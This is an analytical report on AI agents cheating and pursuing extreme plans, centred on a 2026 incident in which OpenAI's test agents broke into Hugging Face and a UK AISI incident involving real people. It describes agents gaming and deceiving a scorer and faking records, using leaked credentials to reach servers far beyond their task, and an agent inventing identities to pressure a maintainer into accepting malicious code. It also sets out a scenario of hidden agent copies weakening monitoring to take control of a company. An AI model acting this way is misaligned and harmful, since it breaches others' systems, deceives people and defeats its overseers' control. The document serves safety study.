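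More thinking time, one form of search strength, has only a weak effect on cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models at low and high levels of reasoning, which for some meant about 2,500 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of text). All six cheated more overall at the high level, but for three the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. Two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning.

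Task difficulty predicts cheating more consistently. Cheating rose with difficulty in all 13 models Thaman tested and in most of those Gui tested, and the worst case in AISI's study came from an impossible task. This supports the prediction that systems turn to forbidden methods as ordinary ones fail, although Claude Opus 5.5 reported the problem, as the critics would expect.

Cheating rates seem to depend on how hard it is to solve a task honestly compared with cheating. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' coding tasks, models cheated more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Both kinds of problem included a wrong test, so no honest program could pass all the tests. But to cheat successfully, a model also had to pass all the correct tests, which took more skill on the hard problems. Thaman's harder task variants left the exploits as easy as before, and models cheated more on them.

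Even if agents cheated equally often on easy and hard problems, cheats would make up a larger share of the accepted results on hard ones. Suppose the parcel company's agent cheats in 2% of its runs and every cheat passes the company's checks. If 85% of honest attempts succeed, about one accepted result in 43 is a cheat. If the problem is so hard that only 5% of honest attempts succeed, almost three in ten accepted results are cheats.

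## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. In most of the experiments on cheating, researchers built in the opportunity to cheat, but OpenAI had not foreseen the plan these agents found. The plan reached level 4, taking access beyond the task.

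Two detailed accounts appeared on the same day in August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices without payment. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, read most of the material. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information.

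### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known weakness that it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without the internet. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

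On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same internal service, and it left a note there asking for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the check they expected. They tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, to learn how the scorer worked, and to falsify the record of their actions.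 About 7% of the transcripts contain faked results, although all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it shared them with the other agents. About 700 agents eventually took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

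A limited search can choose a more extreme plan than a perfect search would. An exhaustive search that knew OpenAI's real scorer would have found that the calculated flag already earned the highest possible score, so it would have had no reason to break into another company. The attack looked worthwhile to the agents only because they had guessed wrongly about the evaluator. OpenAI calls this "a failed metagame" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents believed that the scorer had blocked the simple cheat, so they looked for a more elaborate one, much like the AI in Arbital's story that moves from one forbidden drug to the next.

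### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The two accounts differ about the agents' aim. According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and list every motive it found.

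| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled about 60% of the agents as motivated by the scorer and about 30% by solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. Still, the investigators' account fits the circumstances better, because the agents could already calculate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate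 solution to steal. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack for days after they had the right flag.

The difference affects where the incident falls on the scale. Looking up an answer is common cheating, similar to the searches for leaked software fixes that Gui recorded. Studying the scorer to deceive it is preparation for interfering with the evaluator, which is level 3. In both cases the agents used level 4 methods.

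The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials behaved somewhat like Omohundro's chess robot. They collected internet access, servers and passwords in pursuit of a test score, often without a definite plan for using them. One agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned that other agents' hidden records might contain something new, even if those agents had all failed.

Omohundro's robot also resists being switched off, whereas some of these agents gave up their own runs to help the group. To learn what happened after an agent submitted its answer, the group recruited agents to submit early and lose their chance of success. Others agreed to crash their own target programs as an experiment. They often reasoned that they had already spoiled their own chances and that the information would help hundreds of others. Giving up one run could still serve a shared goal, so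 this isn't evidence that such systems would accept being shut down altogether. It does show that an agent can seek resources without also seeking its own survival.

### Why the plan was within reach

Impossible tasks were a major reason the agents began looking for another route. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. If they are right, models must have found unintended ways to answer at least 70 of those impossible tasks.

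Thaman and Gui found the same pattern in tests, where agents turned to forbidden methods when honest ones failed. This may be partly because an agent that solves its task stops working and can't go looking for anything else. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning effort, and it had given some of them far more than its public products allow. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, however, extra reasoning had only a weak effect on cheating. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find an exploit, but this matters most when the environment contains something useful to find. In this incident, that included a growing store of other agents' discoveries.

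The agents had also learned relevant habits in training. After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found that one agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, had broken into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time, so it took control of its machine and changed the time directly. Training rewarded both agents. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

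Even the later plan had a smaller predecessor. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes, at first to ask for a file that one of them couldn't reach. Another agent that needed the file used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't realize what it meant. The research model was trained during this period.

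Training had already rewarded similar break-ins, and the agents then extended the habit to a larger target, just as Denison and colleagues' model went from altering a checklist to editing its own reward. The incident is therefore not a clean test of whether a capable planner will work out an exploit before any reward has favoured it. The account of how the behaviour arose in training comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

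Sharing discoveries did the most to make a long plan achievable. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries in a row, and each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making each one. A single agent would make all three about once in a billion runs, and the chance that any of 1,200 agents working separately would do so is about 1 in 830,000. If all 1,200 share what they find and work on each step together, the group has a 70% chance of making each discovery and a 34% chance of making all three.

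The real agents behaved in much the same way, keeping what worked, passing it on, and assigning each other jobs. One agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack until one of them confirmed a first way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, more than 90% were involved. That discovery acted as a stepping stone, although no reward function gave credit for it. The agents judged for themselves that it was progress, which a step-by-step search such as evolution cannot do.

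The 1,200 agents on the message board sometimes overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait, and followed theories that turned out to be wrong. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. One agent had the idea of leaving a note, and a few understood it, which was enough to change what hundreds of others did.

In the original test, agents received short, generic instructions that told them to use only the intended weakness, and they made great efforts to get around that rule. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments with the fuller instructions and software it uses in Codex, its coding product. With these, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

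That is a very large effect, and it counts against the idea that a hard task and a capable model are enough to produce an attack. But it is a ratio, so the number of remaining break-ins depends on the baseline rate and the number of runs. If 3% of 20,000 agents had attacked something before, about six would still do so afterwards. Six agents working separately might achieve nothing, but if they left usable notes, they could help other agents begin their own attacks. Better instructions might also make the other agents less willing to copy those six, but tests on single agents wouldn't measure that effect.

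### How much the incident proves

This case is strong evidence that limited searches can reach extreme plans. The agents' objective was to pass a test. No agent came close to considering every plan, and the successful plan took many steps that earned nothing in the test itself. Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so narrowness doesn't explain the attack as it does the circling boat in CoastRunners. One agent admitted this and continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it." Investigators searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

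A few agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and left. In a group that was breaking into computers, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. Ethical objections affected which tactics agents used much more often than they stopped an agent from taking part.

The opposing interpretation is that moving from a practice target to a real one required no new type of plan. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so almost everything they considered was already a kind of break-in. The filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions were off. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the case as "textbook reward hacking". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and argues that they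 "do not make a rogue AI", separating what the models did from what the system around them permitted. The agents' attempts at deception also fit this interpretation, since they were nearly always aimed at the automated scorer and rarely at a person.

These points are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from an agent doing ordinary work. A program that plans delivery routes for the parcel company would have to think of a break-in before attempting one, whereas the hacking agents started with that idea. But the classic arguments still apply to an agent with a modest aim, because they usually start from one. The only goal of Bostrom's paperclip AI was to make a fixed number of paperclips. The incident shows no sign of level 5. The agents were trying to control particular machines for a few days to improve a score, and much of the activity died down on July 12 when many of their runs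 ended, probably because something outside cut them off.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless thinks level 5 is now close. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. She had expected a few agents stealing answers but found hundreds working on projects that outlasted any single agent. She worries that a similar group might next try to keep a hidden copy of itself running inside an AI company. It could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring, and gradually gain control of the company's work as people handed over more of it. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months.

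The 50% is Cotra's personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. The rest of the route also differs in kind from the part these agents covered. They left obvious traces, clashed over shared files and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra grants this, but thinks they could easily have hidden better if their main concern had been people rather than a scorer. A reader replied to her essay that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because a system that tries very hard to finish a task can find communication and concealment useful without wanting anything else. That probably describes what these agents wanted more accurately, but it is less reassuring about what they might do, since Cotra's scenario would also work for agents that only wanted to finish tasks.

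Others doubted OpenAI's motives in publicizing the break-in. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the company's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The break-in itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI had identified the cause, and outside researchers have read the agents' messages. OpenAI also paused some of its most important training, which seems too expensive a step to take just for publicity.

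In the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort in how little damage the attack did. Alexander compares this to calling a hurricane harmless because its outer edge brings only light rain. The comparison is fair if we already know that a hurricane is coming. We know how hurricanes develop from watching many of them, but we have no such record of AI break-ins growing into a takeover. The small amount of damage is weak evidence either way about the danger from later systems.

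### The UK institute's incident

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people. The agents' task was to break into simulated company networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so no agent had to escape containment. It ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

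| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

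This is level 4, and it went further in deceiving people than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents rarely tried to do so and vetoed a plan to email someone. It also weakens the case for blaming impossible tasks. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

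The nine runs out of 43 (about 21%) were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another company's agent had left behind. OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and some that were off limits, but didn't cover what agents could do on the open internet. AISI isn't sure when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. If the agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, its plan was closer to a misunderstanding than to a knowing breach.

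OpenAI describes another incident from the same summer that was clearly a misunderstanding. Irregular, a company that runs security tests, told models to attack a fictional website and said they had no internet access. They had access by mistake, and a real website had the same name as the fictional one. A model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was the target. This was a harmful incident, but it shouldn't count as an extreme plan, because the model carried out the attack the test designers had asked for, only on the wrong site.

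### Complaints from ordinary users

All of these cases come from security tests with reduced safeguards. Reward Hacking in the Wild collects 3,607 complaints about everyday use from software issue pages and discussion sites. A language model rated the harm in each complaint.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
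| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, with irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

Overeagerness, such as an agent doing more than its user asked, is the most common specific complaint and appears in 43.4% of reports. Destructive actions appear in 17.2%. Many of these are probably mistakes with no high-scoring plan behind them, so they aren't examples of extreme plans even when they do serious harm, such as deleting a user's folder.

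The site's compilers say these reports are unverified. The reports also come only from people who noticed a problem and chose to write about it. Someone who loses a week's work is more likely to complain than someone who loses a minute, which would make serious harm look more common than it is. Quiet cheating would look less common than it is, because users may never find out that a program passes its tests only because the agent cheated. Even OpenAI, with a security team and full records, took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

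The collection can't show how often a kind of behaviour occurs, but it can show whether it occurs outside laboratories. Besides the reports of unauthorized access, the classifier labelled 73 reports as unauthorized communication and 49 as misuse of credentials. If even a modest share of these are accurate, agents sometimes exceed their permissions when nobody has asked them to hack anything. That would be evidence against the most reassuring interpretation of the summer's incidents, although a typical case might be an agent opening a file that its user considered private.
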